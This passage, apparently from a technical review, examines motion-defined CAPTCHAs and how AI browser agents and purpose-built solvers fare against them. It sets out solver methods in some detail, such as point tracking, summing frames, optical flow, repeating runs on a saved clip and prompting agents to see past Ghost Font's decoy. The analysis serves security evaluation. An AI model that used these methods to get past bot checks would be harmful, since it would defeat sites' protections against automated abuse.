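Liu and colleagues partly tested the case of an attacker who knows the scheme. They had Gemini 3 Pro read the code that generates and checks each type of puzzle and write a hint for solving it. With these hints, Gemini 3 Flash raised its average over all types from 3.2% to 6.4%. The whole gain came from Red Dot, a puzzle that requires timed clicks on dots as they appear, where its score rose from 15% to 100%. On the motion-defined types, a hint could tell the agent to look for movement, but the agent still had only its screenshots, and it solved four of 140 puzzles with hints compared with six without.

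The 98.8% human score comes from people with a computer science background. They solved 68 of 70 motion-defined puzzles and took an average of 71.8 seconds on the hidden jigsaw. Eight people without that background, including two aged 10–20 and one over 80, solved 85.2% of puzzles across all types. The oldest scored lowest, at 66.7%. Liu and colleagues don't break down this group's results by puzzle type, so the motion puzzles may have been easier or harder for them than the others. At the group's overall rate, a site using the full mix of puzzles would turn away about one in seven such visitors on the first attempt.

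Random speckle is also hard to compress. The motion-defined puzzles averaged 3.6 to 9.7 megabytes, depending on the type, compared with less than 0.8 for the types with visible moving objects. At 10 megabits per second, an average puzzle of the largest type would take nearly eight seconds to load.

The agents were expensive for an attacker to use. Testing GPT-5.2 cost $3,122, which Liu and colleagues' project page gives as $6.02 per puzzle. That figure is the total divided by 519 puzzles, but GPT-5.2 attempted only 135. If the total covers only those attempts, each attempt cost about $23 and each success about $390. Even at $6.02 per attempt, a success would cost about $100. Gemini 3 Flash was far cheaper, at 1.3 cents per attempt and roughly 46 cents per success, but its cost per success was still much more than hired people charge.

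### MVCAP: the same puzzles with and without a background

The CAPTCHAs that Zhang and colleagues built from common motion, rotating objects and human actions are called Motion Vision CAPTCHA, or MVCAP. Their test has 600 puzzles, 200 at each of three levels:

- Text: a four-character string made of dots that drift in the opposite direction to the background dots.
- Objects: a three-dimensional object, such as a car or a planter, that rotates while the dots on it and behind it also drift.
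- Actions: a human movement recorded by motion capture and shown as a few points of light among other drifting points.

The levels represent different kinds of motion perception and aren't meant to form a scale from easy to hard.

Zhang and colleagues also made a foreground-only copy of the puzzles, with the same targets, questions, options and web page but no background dots. An agent that fails the full puzzle because it can't operate the page or doesn't understand the question should fail the copy too.

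Ten models attempted the CAPTCHAs through Browser Use, a framework that lets a model control a web browser. In a separate offline test, the same models worked without a browser and received ten frames per second of each three-second clip, or 30 of its 90 frames. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the ten models.

| Level | Full puzzle, browser | Foreground only, browser | Full puzzle, offline | Foreground only, offline | People, full puzzle |
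|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 13.5–17.0% | 79.0–100% | 12.0–21.5% | 94.5–100% | 100% |
| Objects | 13.5–17.0% | 22.5–75.5% | 13.0–24.5% | 59.6–78.5% | 100% |
| Actions | 14.5–20.5% | 13.0–29.5% | 16.7–23.0% | 21.5–33.2% | 98.8% |
| Average | 13.8–16.8% | 39.7–68.0% | 17.0–20.9% | 61.9–70.0% | 99.6% |

Guessing among the six options would score 16.7%. In the text control, the agents could use the page and read the characters, so the background must have caused nearly all the failures on text. In one object puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the full version as scattered noise and guessed a car, but recognised a planter once the background was removed.

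In the control without the background, the dots form a readable word in a single frame, so the agent can ignore the movement. The control therefore shows that separating the target from its background is the hard part, but not that the agents can perceive motion when it is easy to see.

On the action puzzles, however, most agents stayed close to chance even when nothing surrounded the figure, and some scored slightly lower than on the full puzzles. They apparently couldn't name an action from a few points of light, whether or not they could pick out those points. Low scores on the full action puzzles are therefore weak evidence that the camouflage works.

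The browser was not the main obstacle either. In the offline test, the models received a regular series of frames, and their average on the full puzzles rose by only a few points. However, Zhang and colleagues tested people only on the full-speed clips, and people also struggled to read SpookyBench's words at ten frames per second. The missing frames could therefore explain some of the gap between people and models in the offline test.

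### Whether 20.8% is better than guessing

According to the abstract, the best browser agent scored 16.8% on the full puzzles, but that is the best score only with Browser Use. Zhang and colleagues also tested three models with their developers' own computer-use tools. GPT-5.4 scored 20.8%, Gemini 3 Flash 15.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 15.2%.

GPT-5.4 solved 125 of the 600 puzzles. A solver that guesses at random gets 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of

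√(600 × 1/6 × 5/6) ≈ 9.1 puzzles,

or about 1.5 percentage points. GPT-5.4 was therefore 2.7 standard deviations above chance, which a single guesser would reach or exceed about 0.45% of the time. But there were 13 browser agents, and the chance that at least one of 13 independent guessers does this well is

1 − (1 − 0.0045)¹³ ≈ 6%.

GPT-5.4 may have recognised some of the puzzles, but its score of 20.8% is not convincing evidence that it did. If it recognised a share k of them and guessed the rest with a one-in-six chance of being right, then k + (1 − k)/6 = 0.208, so k is about 5%.

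This calculation assumes that the agents guessed at random, but many apparently did not. Seven of the ten Browser Use agents scored exactly 13.5% on text, and four scored exactly 13.5% on objects. Independent guessers would almost never get the same score so often. These agents most likely kept giving the same default answer, perhaps the first option, and it was right in 27 of the 200 puzzles. In that case, their slightly below-chance scores reflect where the right answers happened to be and aren't evidence that the puzzles misled them.

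Always choosing the same position could raise a score. If a generator places the right answers at random among six positions, the most frequent one will typically be right in about 20% of 200 puzzles, so an agent that always chose it would score about 20% on a level without seeing anything. GPT-5.4 scored exactly 20.0% on both text and objects with its developer's tools. Zhang and colleagues could rule out this explanation by reordering the options and repeating the test.

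In the offline test, all ten models scored above the 16.7% expected by chance, with an average of 18.8%. That average is more than four standard deviations above chance if the models' errors were independent, but only about 1.4 if the models all tended to choose the same wrong answers. The models may have extracted a little information from the frames, but if so, they recognised only two or three puzzles in 100.

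Scores near chance still leave a website exposed, because a script that clicks one of six options at random passes 16.7% of the time and costs almost nothing to run. Given three attempts, it passes at least once 42% of the time. Even a pass rate of a few percent can be profitable for a spammer, so a site would have to require at least three MVCAP puzzles in a row, which cuts random success to about 0.5%. People would still pass all three 98.8% of the time, if their 99.6% pass rate holds independently for each puzzle.

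DOT-BI avoids this problem by asking for a number, which is much harder to guess. The table compares the three studies.

| | DOT-BI | Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, motion-defined types | MVCAP, full puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2025 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Answer | Three-digit number | Count, click, selection, word or jigsaw | One of six options |
| Attackers | Two multimodal models, one of which ran code | Browser agents using six models | 13 browser agents; ten models given frames |
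| Machine sample | One clip, ten attempts per model | 140 puzzles for four models, 35 for two | 600 puzzles |
| People | 181 of 182 online; 27 of 27 in a laboratory | 68 of 70, computer science background | 99.6%, 30 participants |
| Best machine score | 0 of 10 | 4 of 140 | 20.8% in a browser, 20.9% offline |
| Random guessing | Close to 0% | Varies by type | 16.7% |

### Models released since mid-2026

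None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, and nobody seems to have published a test of those models on the same puzzles. The nearest evidence is an anecdote in Popular Science, which reports that the creator of Ghost Font tried it on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and that both failed to read the hidden text.

In November 2026, Ding, Zhai and colleagues, in *TuringSpace*, tested the newest models on 125 interactive puzzles about space and movement. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, compared with 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 65.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for Gemini 4 Argon. The designers avoided animation and time limits. They argue that several of Liu and colleagues' puzzles depend on animation or timed clicks that screenshots can't convey, so an agent that fails them may not lack the ability to solve them. That criticism also applies to MVCAP's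 browser test, but not to its offline test, where the models received the frames directly.

One group of puzzles in *TuringSpace* requires the agent to step through up to 16 still frames and track or predict the movement of objects or people. Astra solved 52.0% of these, compared with about 80% of the other puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 did best among the models, with 54.7%, while people solved 94.7%. Following a scene across frames was still a weak point for the strongest models in late 2026. Because the objects are recognisable in every frame, these scores don't show whether the same models could find a shape hidden in speckle.

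Training has also improved results on some of the Next-Gen puzzles. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter agent, trained to operate graphical interfaces, that solved 47.6% of puzzles from 15 of the 27 types. The best general-purpose model in the comparison solved 20.4%. The report attributes the agent's performance to its skill at counting, rotation, occlusion, changes of viewpoint and following paths. The 5.9% from February is therefore no longer the limit of what agents can do on the benchmark as a whole, but this result is little evidence of how well they can solve the seven motion-defined types.

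### Attackers that the tests left out

No study tested a dedicated solver that measures motion. In the browser tests by Liu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, the agents couldn't run programs on the clips either. Zhang and colleagues define their attacker as a multimodal model that has to solve the puzzle by operating the page. This definition fits many commercial browser agents, but an attacker with money at stake has no reason to accept the restriction. The browser has to receive the whole animation to play it, so the attacker could run a program on it.

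MVCAP's clips repeat every 90 frames, which makes even screenshots more useful. Two screenshots taken at unrelated moments have about a 4% chance of falling one or two frames apart in the cycle. Ten screenshots form 45 pairs, so about two of those pairs should be that close. A program could compare every pair, but the browser agents in the study had no such program.

The foreground-only scores roughly indicate how well agents would do if a program removed the background dots perfectly, because the remaining puzzle would look much like the control. Seven of the ten Browser Use agents read at least 96% of the foreground-only text puzzles. The best agent recognised 75.5% of the objects but only 29.5% of the actions. Real programs would leave some background behind and might remove parts of the target, which would lower these scores. However, a solver trained on point-light figures could do better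 on actions than a general-purpose model.

Zhang and colleagues say that they want to measure a gap in current agents, not to claim that machines will never close it. Yet they conclude that motion-defined perception remains "a robust foundation" for telling people and machines apart. Their evidence supports this conclusion only for agents that view pages through screenshots and for models that receive ten frames per second without any tools.

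## Solvers that analyse motion, from NuCaptcha to Ghost Font

The tests on browser agents left out solvers that measure motion. Researchers built such solvers long before multimodal models existed, and in 2012 one solved most of the puzzles it tried from a commercial animated CAPTCHA. Designers then hid the letters in noise, and five years later another solver recovered them. The contest between designers and solvers resumed in 2026 with Ghost Font, and the solvers now include models that can write their own motion analysis.

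### NuCaptcha's moving letters

Proposals for animated CAPTCHAs go back to at least 2004, and later ones used 3D animation or asked visitors to recognise moving objects. The best-known commercial version was NuCaptcha, which was advertised as the most secure and usable CAPTCHA and served millions of video puzzles a day. Each puzzle was a six-second loop in which a line of text moved over a filmed scene, such as waves on a beach. The text was a few white words followed by three red characters that rotated as they moved, and the visitor typed the red characters. Each red character came from a set of 20, so a random guess had a 1 in 8,000 chance of being correct.

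Xu, Reynaga and colleagues published the attack in 2012 in *Security and Usability Challenges of Moving-Object CAPTCHAs*, which tested solvers on puzzles from NuCaptcha's demonstration page. They are not the team that surveyed adversarial CAPTCHAs. They extended the work in 2013 in *Security Analysis and Related Usability of Motion-based CAPTCHAs*.

Their simplest solver ignored the motion. It took ten frames at random, found the red pixels, cut them into three equal parts and used a small neural network to read each part. For each position, it averaged the network's probabilities over the ten frames and chose the most likely character. This solved 36.3% of 4,000 puzzles. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 74% of the time. Another researcher, Elie Bursztein, broke NuCaptcha at about the same time, also by treating the video as separate pictures.

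The second solver used the motion, mainly to separate one character from the next. Overlapping characters are hard to separate in a still picture, which is why designers of still CAPTCHAs use overlap too. But two corners of the same letter K stay the same distance apart as the K moves and turns, while the distance between a corner of the K and a corner of the letter beside it changes. The solver followed hundreds of such points from frame to frame and grouped those that stayed a nearly constant distance apart. It also used motion to find the characters. Points on the filmed background rarely stayed trackable for long, and only the red characters rotated, so the solver didn't need to know their colour.

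With motion, the solver read 151 of 200 puzzles, or 75.5%. It read 154 when it also masked the character it was most confident about and reread the others, but three more puzzles are too few to show that masking helped. Xu and colleagues cite human pass rates of 75% to 90% for CAPTCHAs, which puts the solver near the bottom of the human range.

Halving the frame rate from 30 to 15 frames per second reduced the success rate to 60.5%. The tracking method relies on points moving only a little between frames, so the larger jumps probably caused it to lose some of them.

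On a rented eight-core machine, the attack took about 15 seconds per puzzle, including 11 seconds for tracking. A graphics card cut the total to under six seconds. Solving a thousand puzzles cost 42 cents, compared with about $2 for human solvers at the time. The movement was meant to protect the characters, but it helped the attack because, as Xu and colleagues explain, a moving puzzle gives the attacker many views of the same target.

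The researchers solved saved copies of the puzzles rather than puzzles on a live login page, so their results don't measure other checks a site might make, such as how a visitor moves the mouse. NuCaptcha gave harder puzzles to visitors who behaved suspiciously. These mainly overlapped the characters more, and the researchers also tested greater overlap.

### Longer, fainter and more crowded letters

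Xu and colleagues built their own generator, set it to match NuCaptcha's videos, and tried three ways of making the puzzle harder.

The first was to add more characters. With 23 characters, the solver still succeeded 5% of the time, which means it read about 88% of individual characters correctly, since 0.88 to the 23rd power is about 0.05. That is close to its 90% on three-character puzzles, so length added almost no difficulty per character. Under the strictest standard the researchers cite, machines may succeed at most 0.01% of the time. At 88% per character, a puzzle would need about 71 characters to meet that standard, and a person who reads 98% of characters correctly would get all 71 right less than a quarter of the time.

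The second way was to overlap the characters more. In a standard puzzle, the centres of neighbouring characters were 0.95 character widths apart. In the example pictures for NuCaptcha's "very secure" mode, the distance was 0.78, and the solver still broke more than half of the puzzles with that spacing. At 0.49, where the outer two characters together completely covered the middle one, its success rate fell to 5%. The third way was to make the characters transparent. With a blend of 20% character and 80% background, the solver again succeeded about 5% of the time.

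The researchers then tested people on the versions that limited the solver's success rate to 5%. They considered that rate far too high for real security, but a puzzle that people can't use at that setting would also be unusable at a stricter one. Twenty-five students and university staff tried ten puzzles of each kind. They solved significantly fewer puzzles in each of the three harder versions than in the standard one. They skipped 35% of the transparent puzzles on a forest background, and some said they couldn't find the letters at all. The researchers had dropped an earlier version, in which 23 characters scrolled past, because it made people so angry in a pilot test.

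All three changes leave the characters as solid shapes with a steady appearance, so a tracker can still follow them. The designer has to remove that steady appearance to stop the tracker.

### Emerging images, or letters made of unreliable outlines

The fourth version did this with an idea from computer graphics called emerging images, which Mitra and colleagues introduced in 2009 for three-dimensional objects. People can see an object in such an image, even in a still picture, although the individual specks that form it are meaningless. Xu and colleagues applied the idea to NuCaptcha's flat characters, in videos whose specks change from frame to frame.

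The generator starts each frame with random noise n, which has an average of zero, and mixes in some of the previous frame. It then measures E, the strength of the edge at each pixel of the hidden picture, and multiplies the noise there by e^(E/0.6). A pixel turns black if

n · e^(E/0.6) ≤ t,

where t is a fixed negative threshold, and white otherwise. The multiplication makes the noise larger along the outlines of the characters, so more pixels there pass the threshold. Suppose that t is 1.5 standard deviations below zero. Away from any edge, about 7% of pixels turn black. At an edge of strength 0.6, the noise is 2.7 times as large and about 29% turn black. A single frame therefore shows broken bits of outline among specks that look much the same, and the next frame shows different bits.

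The motion-tracking solver solved none of 100 such puzzles, so its true success rate is probably below about 3%. The study's 25 participants solved about as many of these puzzles as standard ones, with no significant difference in success rate or time, but they liked them less, and one called the effect "hideous". With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

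The solver scored zero because it needs corners it can follow, and the researchers had specifically designed the puzzle without them. The puzzle looked like what designers wanted, but the researchers claimed only that the result held for the attacks of the day.

Each frame of an emerging image reveals a little of the answer, because specks are more common along the outlines, whereas every possible answer is equally likely to produce a given frame of a well-made motion-defined puzzle. If a program could line up 30 frames of an emerging image, a pixel on an outline would be black in about nine of them and a pixel elsewhere in about two. Adding frames together is therefore a natural attack, as it is against letters that stand still under fresh noise.

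### Adding up the outlines

Gao, Mohamed and colleagues (2017), in *Emerging-Image Motion CAPTCHAs*, exploited this weakness. The characters wobbled and turned as they crossed the screen, so the solver couldn't simply add up the whole clip, but over two or three frames the wobble was tiny. Puzzle designers can't make it much faster, because a letter that turned 10 degrees per frame would turn 150 degrees in half a second and nobody could read it.

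The solver therefore worked in stages, first recovering the nearly static background and removing it. It then combined two or three neighbouring frames into a slightly clearer outline, compared several outlines from different moments while allowing for rotation, and kept the parts that recurred. Finally, it matched the result against templates of letters and digits.

Gao and colleagues had only two original puzzles from Xu's team. They ran the solver 100 times on each, starting from a different frame each time, and it gave the right answer in 65% of runs on one and 52% on the other. Two puzzles are too few to estimate a success rate for the scheme, and the percentages understate how well the attack worked on those two. An attacker could run the solver many times on the same saved clip and submit only the most common answer, which would have been right for both puzzles and used a single attempt.

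For a larger test they had to rebuild the generator, because the published description left out some settings. They argue that their version showed less of each outline than the original and was therefore at least as hard. The table gives success rates on eight groups of 500 three-character puzzles. "Repetition" controls how much of the visible outline carries over from one frame to the next. The last column covers puzzles with about 6% fewer outline pixels.

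| Repetition | Movement per frame | More outline visible | Less outline visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 pixels | 89.2% | 80.4% |
| 0.5 | 3 pixels | 76.8% | 66.2% |
| 0.7 | 2 pixels | 57.8% | 51.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 pixels | 48.8% | 40.6% |

Even the lowest rate, 40.6%, gives an attacker at least one success in three independent attempts 79% of the time.

Repetition affected the solver's success rate the most. When consecutive frames show mostly the same specks, combining them adds little, and the character has turned by the time new parts of its outline appear. At a repetition of 0.9, the solver rarely succeeded. High repetition might be an easy defence, but the user study compared whole schemes rather than individual settings, so it doesn't show whether people could still read the characters at 0.9. People also combine what they see over time, so they might have the same difficulty.

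The researchers played the two-pixel puzzles at 27 frames per second and the three-pixel ones at 20, so the characters crossed the screen at 54 and 60 pixels per second, which would have looked almost the same to a viewer. But with the three-pixel puzzles, the solver received a quarter fewer frames with larger jumps between them, and its success rate was 9 to 14 percentage points lower. Lowering the frame rate may therefore be an easy way to hinder this kind of solver, at least until people start to struggle too, as they did at ten frames per second in SpookyBench.

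The solver's overall success rate on four-character puzzles was about 67%. Most of the drop came from a crude step that divided the word into equal parts, which works badly when a wide M or W stands beside narrower letters. The solver succeeded on 30% of the 40 words (out of 101) with such a mix, so it must have solved about 91% of the rest. An attacker who improved that step would probably have recovered most of the loss.

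The attack took about 96 seconds per puzzle on a laptop, while people took under seven. The researchers hadn't optimised their code, and they expected faster code and parallel processing to shorten the attack considerably.

### A repair with no measured success rate

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes. The first moves the background quickly in random directions, so the solver can't recover it as a fixed scene. The second turns the characters about a vertical axis and resizes them at random, so their outlines change in width and size as well as angle, and outlines from different moments no longer match.

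The paper reports that this version defeats the attack but gives no success rate. It also says that the new puzzle resists nearly all common attacks that accumulate information over time. That claim is a prediction by the puzzle's designers, much like the one they had just disproved. A flat letter turning about a vertical axis only gets narrower and wider, and an attacker could make the solver search over width and size too. Twenty widths and ten sizes would mean 200 times as many comparisons, a serious burden for the laptop in the study but a much smaller one for a modern graphics card.

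The added difficulty for people was measurable. Each of 120 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk solved ten puzzles of each kind and then rated them on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. Industrial software usually scores 70 or more on this scale.

| Puzzle | Solved | Average time | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuCaptcha | 96.2% | 6.2 s | 79.6 |
| Emerging images | 92.3% | 6.7 s | 58.1 |
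| Repaired version | 83.5% | 10.0 s | 45.1 |

People improved with practice, but most visitors to a site would have had little, since they would be seeing the puzzle for the first or second time. The paper gives two conflicting success rates for the first try at the repaired version, 76.7% in a table and 52% in the text. If the lower figure is right, almost half of new visitors would fail their first attempt.

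Gao and colleagues reported that nobody had deployed emerging-image CAPTCHAs as of 2017. NuCaptcha served millions of puzzles a day, but people and programs could read its letters in a single frame, so those puzzles aren't evidence about noise that hides letters. Outside researchers measured the success rates for NuCaptcha on saved videos, so the rates don't show how many bots the service stopped in practice or how many customers it drove away.

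### Ghost Font

Eric Lu, a designer at the typography company Mixfont, released Ghost Font in July 2026. It removes the leak that broke emerging images. A visitor types up to 36 characters and gets a video in which dots drift up inside the letters and down outside them. The dots look the same everywhere, so a still frame reveals none of the message.

Lu had a precedent in mind, the typeface ZXX, which the designer Sang Mun released in 2013. It hid letters under camouflage and false marks so that text-recognition software couldn't read them. Mixfont's project page, *Ghost Font*, reports that ChatGPT 5.5 read a sample of ZXX from one prompt.

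Each Ghost Font video also contains a second, faint message that doesn't move, which Popular Science reports as "written in Ghost Font". When a program blurs a frame or averages many frames, the drifting dots blend into an even grey, but the fixed message remains readable. An agent is likely to try these methods first and would therefore recover the wrong message.

Lu tested the videos on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, both of which could write and run code. Each read the decoy and missed the real message. Mixfont says the agents struggled until a prompt specified the technique to look for. It also concedes that an agent able to run code can decode the message by analysing the dots' motion, which is why Lu added the decoy. It recommends encryption for anyone who really wants to hide a message.

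The page shows one failure for each of the two models and doesn't say how many times Lu tried. It also describes a 19-minute attempt by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro that ended in an invented message. Lu presents this as an example of what happens with a single screenshot. If the model had only a screenshot, its failure isn't evidence of weakness, because the screenshot didn't contain the message.

Journalists' trials add little to this. Popular Science reports that the font also appeared to beat the models in Creative Bloq's trials. For Supercar Blondie's *Man creates 'ghost font' that all humans can read*, the writer gave ChatGPT a video containing the words "Hello Robot", which it failed to read after almost five minutes. The article's suggestion that the chatbot looked at each frame separately is a guess, because the writer couldn't see how it worked. Tom's Guide's *Someone created a 'Ghost Font' that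 humans can read but AI can't* reports that some developers got models to read the font by explaining the illusion or letting a model analyse the frames.

Users who posted their own trials online disagreed about whether models could read Ghost Font. Much of the disagreement came from the demonstration's design. Its default message was "GHOST FONT", and the decoy also contained those words, so a model that found only the decoy could appear to have succeeded. Several people announced a success and then learned from others that their model had read the wrong text. Reports from people who had typed their own message were more informative.

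| Who tried it | Model | Help given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixfont | Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | None | Read the decoy |
| Mixfont | The same agents | Told the exact technique | Decoded the message |
| Supercar Blondie | ChatGPT | None | Failed |
| A user | GPT-5.6, own message | None | Read it by computing optical flow |
| A user | GPT-5.6 Sol, default message | None | Answered "GHOST FONT" after over 13 minutes |
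| A user | Claude Fable | Told to use an image-processing library | Wrote a program that revealed the text |

Every row is an anecdote with no stated number of attempts, and people are more likely to post a surprising result than a dull one. The overlap in wording makes the fifth row ambiguous, but it was probably a real success. When the same user submitted a still frame, the model returned the whole decoy. For the video, it described the picture as defined by motion and returned only the two words of the true message.

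The reports do not contradict Lu's results, since a model that finds the message in one run out of ten will produce reports of both success and failure. Measuring the rate would require running each model many times, with and without a hint, on new messages that share no words with the decoy. Tom's Guide suggests that readers try a small version of this test by asking a model what message the animation contains, then asking again with an instruction to analyse the motion over time.

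### Seeing motion, thinking of it and computing it

The difference between those two prompts matters because a solver can read a motion-defined message in more than one way, and each way requires different abilities.

A solver may see the motion directly, as people do. The models in SpookyBench couldn't, although GPT-4o read many of the shapes once a program had drawn the motion boundaries for it. Lu expects that a model built for video will eventually read Ghost Font directly, but the table contains no example of this. In the successes where users described the method, the model had written a program.

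A solver that can't detect motion directly may still be able to compute it. This is easy for Ghost Font because both sets of dots move steadily in straight lines, so a program can find the letters by shifting one frame over another. One user did this in about 20 lines of code. Motion in DOT-BI is harder to compute because its textures also change scale, and GPT-5 failed on it even when the prompt explained how the clip worked. The later successes on Ghost Font may be due as much to the easier puzzle as to better models.

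An agent must also discover that motion carries the message. Given a noisy video and the question "what does this say?", it could raise the contrast, blur the picture, average the frames, look for hidden data in the file or compare frames for movement. It would finish in seconds if it knew which method to use.

The decoy attacks this search. Without it, every wrong analysis produces more noise, so the agent knows it has failed and tries something else. With it, some of the wrong analyses produce a sentence, and the agent has no obvious reason to go on. Suppose an agent tries its methods in random order and stops at the first readable text. If d methods reveal the decoy and k reveal the message, it ends with the message with probability

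k / (k + d).

An agent that chooses at random among four methods that find the decoy and one that finds the message has a 20% chance of finding the message first. Without the decoy, the same agent would always reach the message if it kept trying. The real odds are probably worse than 20%, because agents don't choose at random, and contrast and blurring help reveal the text in most pictures.

The decoy does not affect the other two abilities in this way. A program that measures movement finds the moving letters with or without a fixed pattern underneath, and a viewer who sees the motion clearly can ignore the faint text. This fits Mixfont's report that a description of the technique was enough, since the description removes the need to search for a method but does not change the calculation.

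Lu's next project, Mixfont's *Decoy Font*, uses a decoy without motion. It draws every character twice in the same place, with the decoy as thin sharp outlines and the real letter as a blurred dark mass behind them. People read the real message by squinting or stepping back. Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026) shows Gemini 3.5 with Thinking reading "BINGE SHOWS" in a picture whose real message was "SLEEP EARLY". One user reported that a Gemini model read both messages in another such picture when asked whether it could see both, though the question revealed that there was a second message. If that is typical, the model could read the blurred letters but had stopped at the sharp ones.

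### Ghost Font as a CAPTCHA

Mixfont suggests that a CAPTCHA could use Ghost Font, but only as an idea to explore. When GPT-5 failed on DOT-BI, it gave no answer, but a solver that reads Ghost Font's decoy would submit it as the answer, using up an attempt and showing the website that it is probably a machine.

The decoy would also fool some people. Users reported seeing only the decoy, particularly on phones, where the dots are so small that they blur together. One user found that turning the phone sideways changed which message was readable. Others complained of headaches or couldn't read either text. Mixfont calls the letters "immediately readable to a human eye" near the top of its page and "pretty hard for humans to read" near the bottom, and it reports no trial of how well people can read them.

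The decoy would also lose most of its value once attackers recognised the scheme. The decoy text includes the name Ghost Font, so a model with information about the project could treat it as a cue to look for movement. A designer can change the wording, but a solver could still infer from a rejected answer that the readable text was wrong.

More fundamentally, an attacker has to discover the method only once. If an unaided agent works it out in 5% of runs, which would be a low pass rate on a CAPTCHA, the attacker needs about 20 runs on average to get a working program, and can check the result by watching the clip. The program then reads new puzzles without any search and at almost no cost, until the designer changes the motion enough to break it. The attacker can also skip these runs by describing the technique in the prompt, as Lu did.
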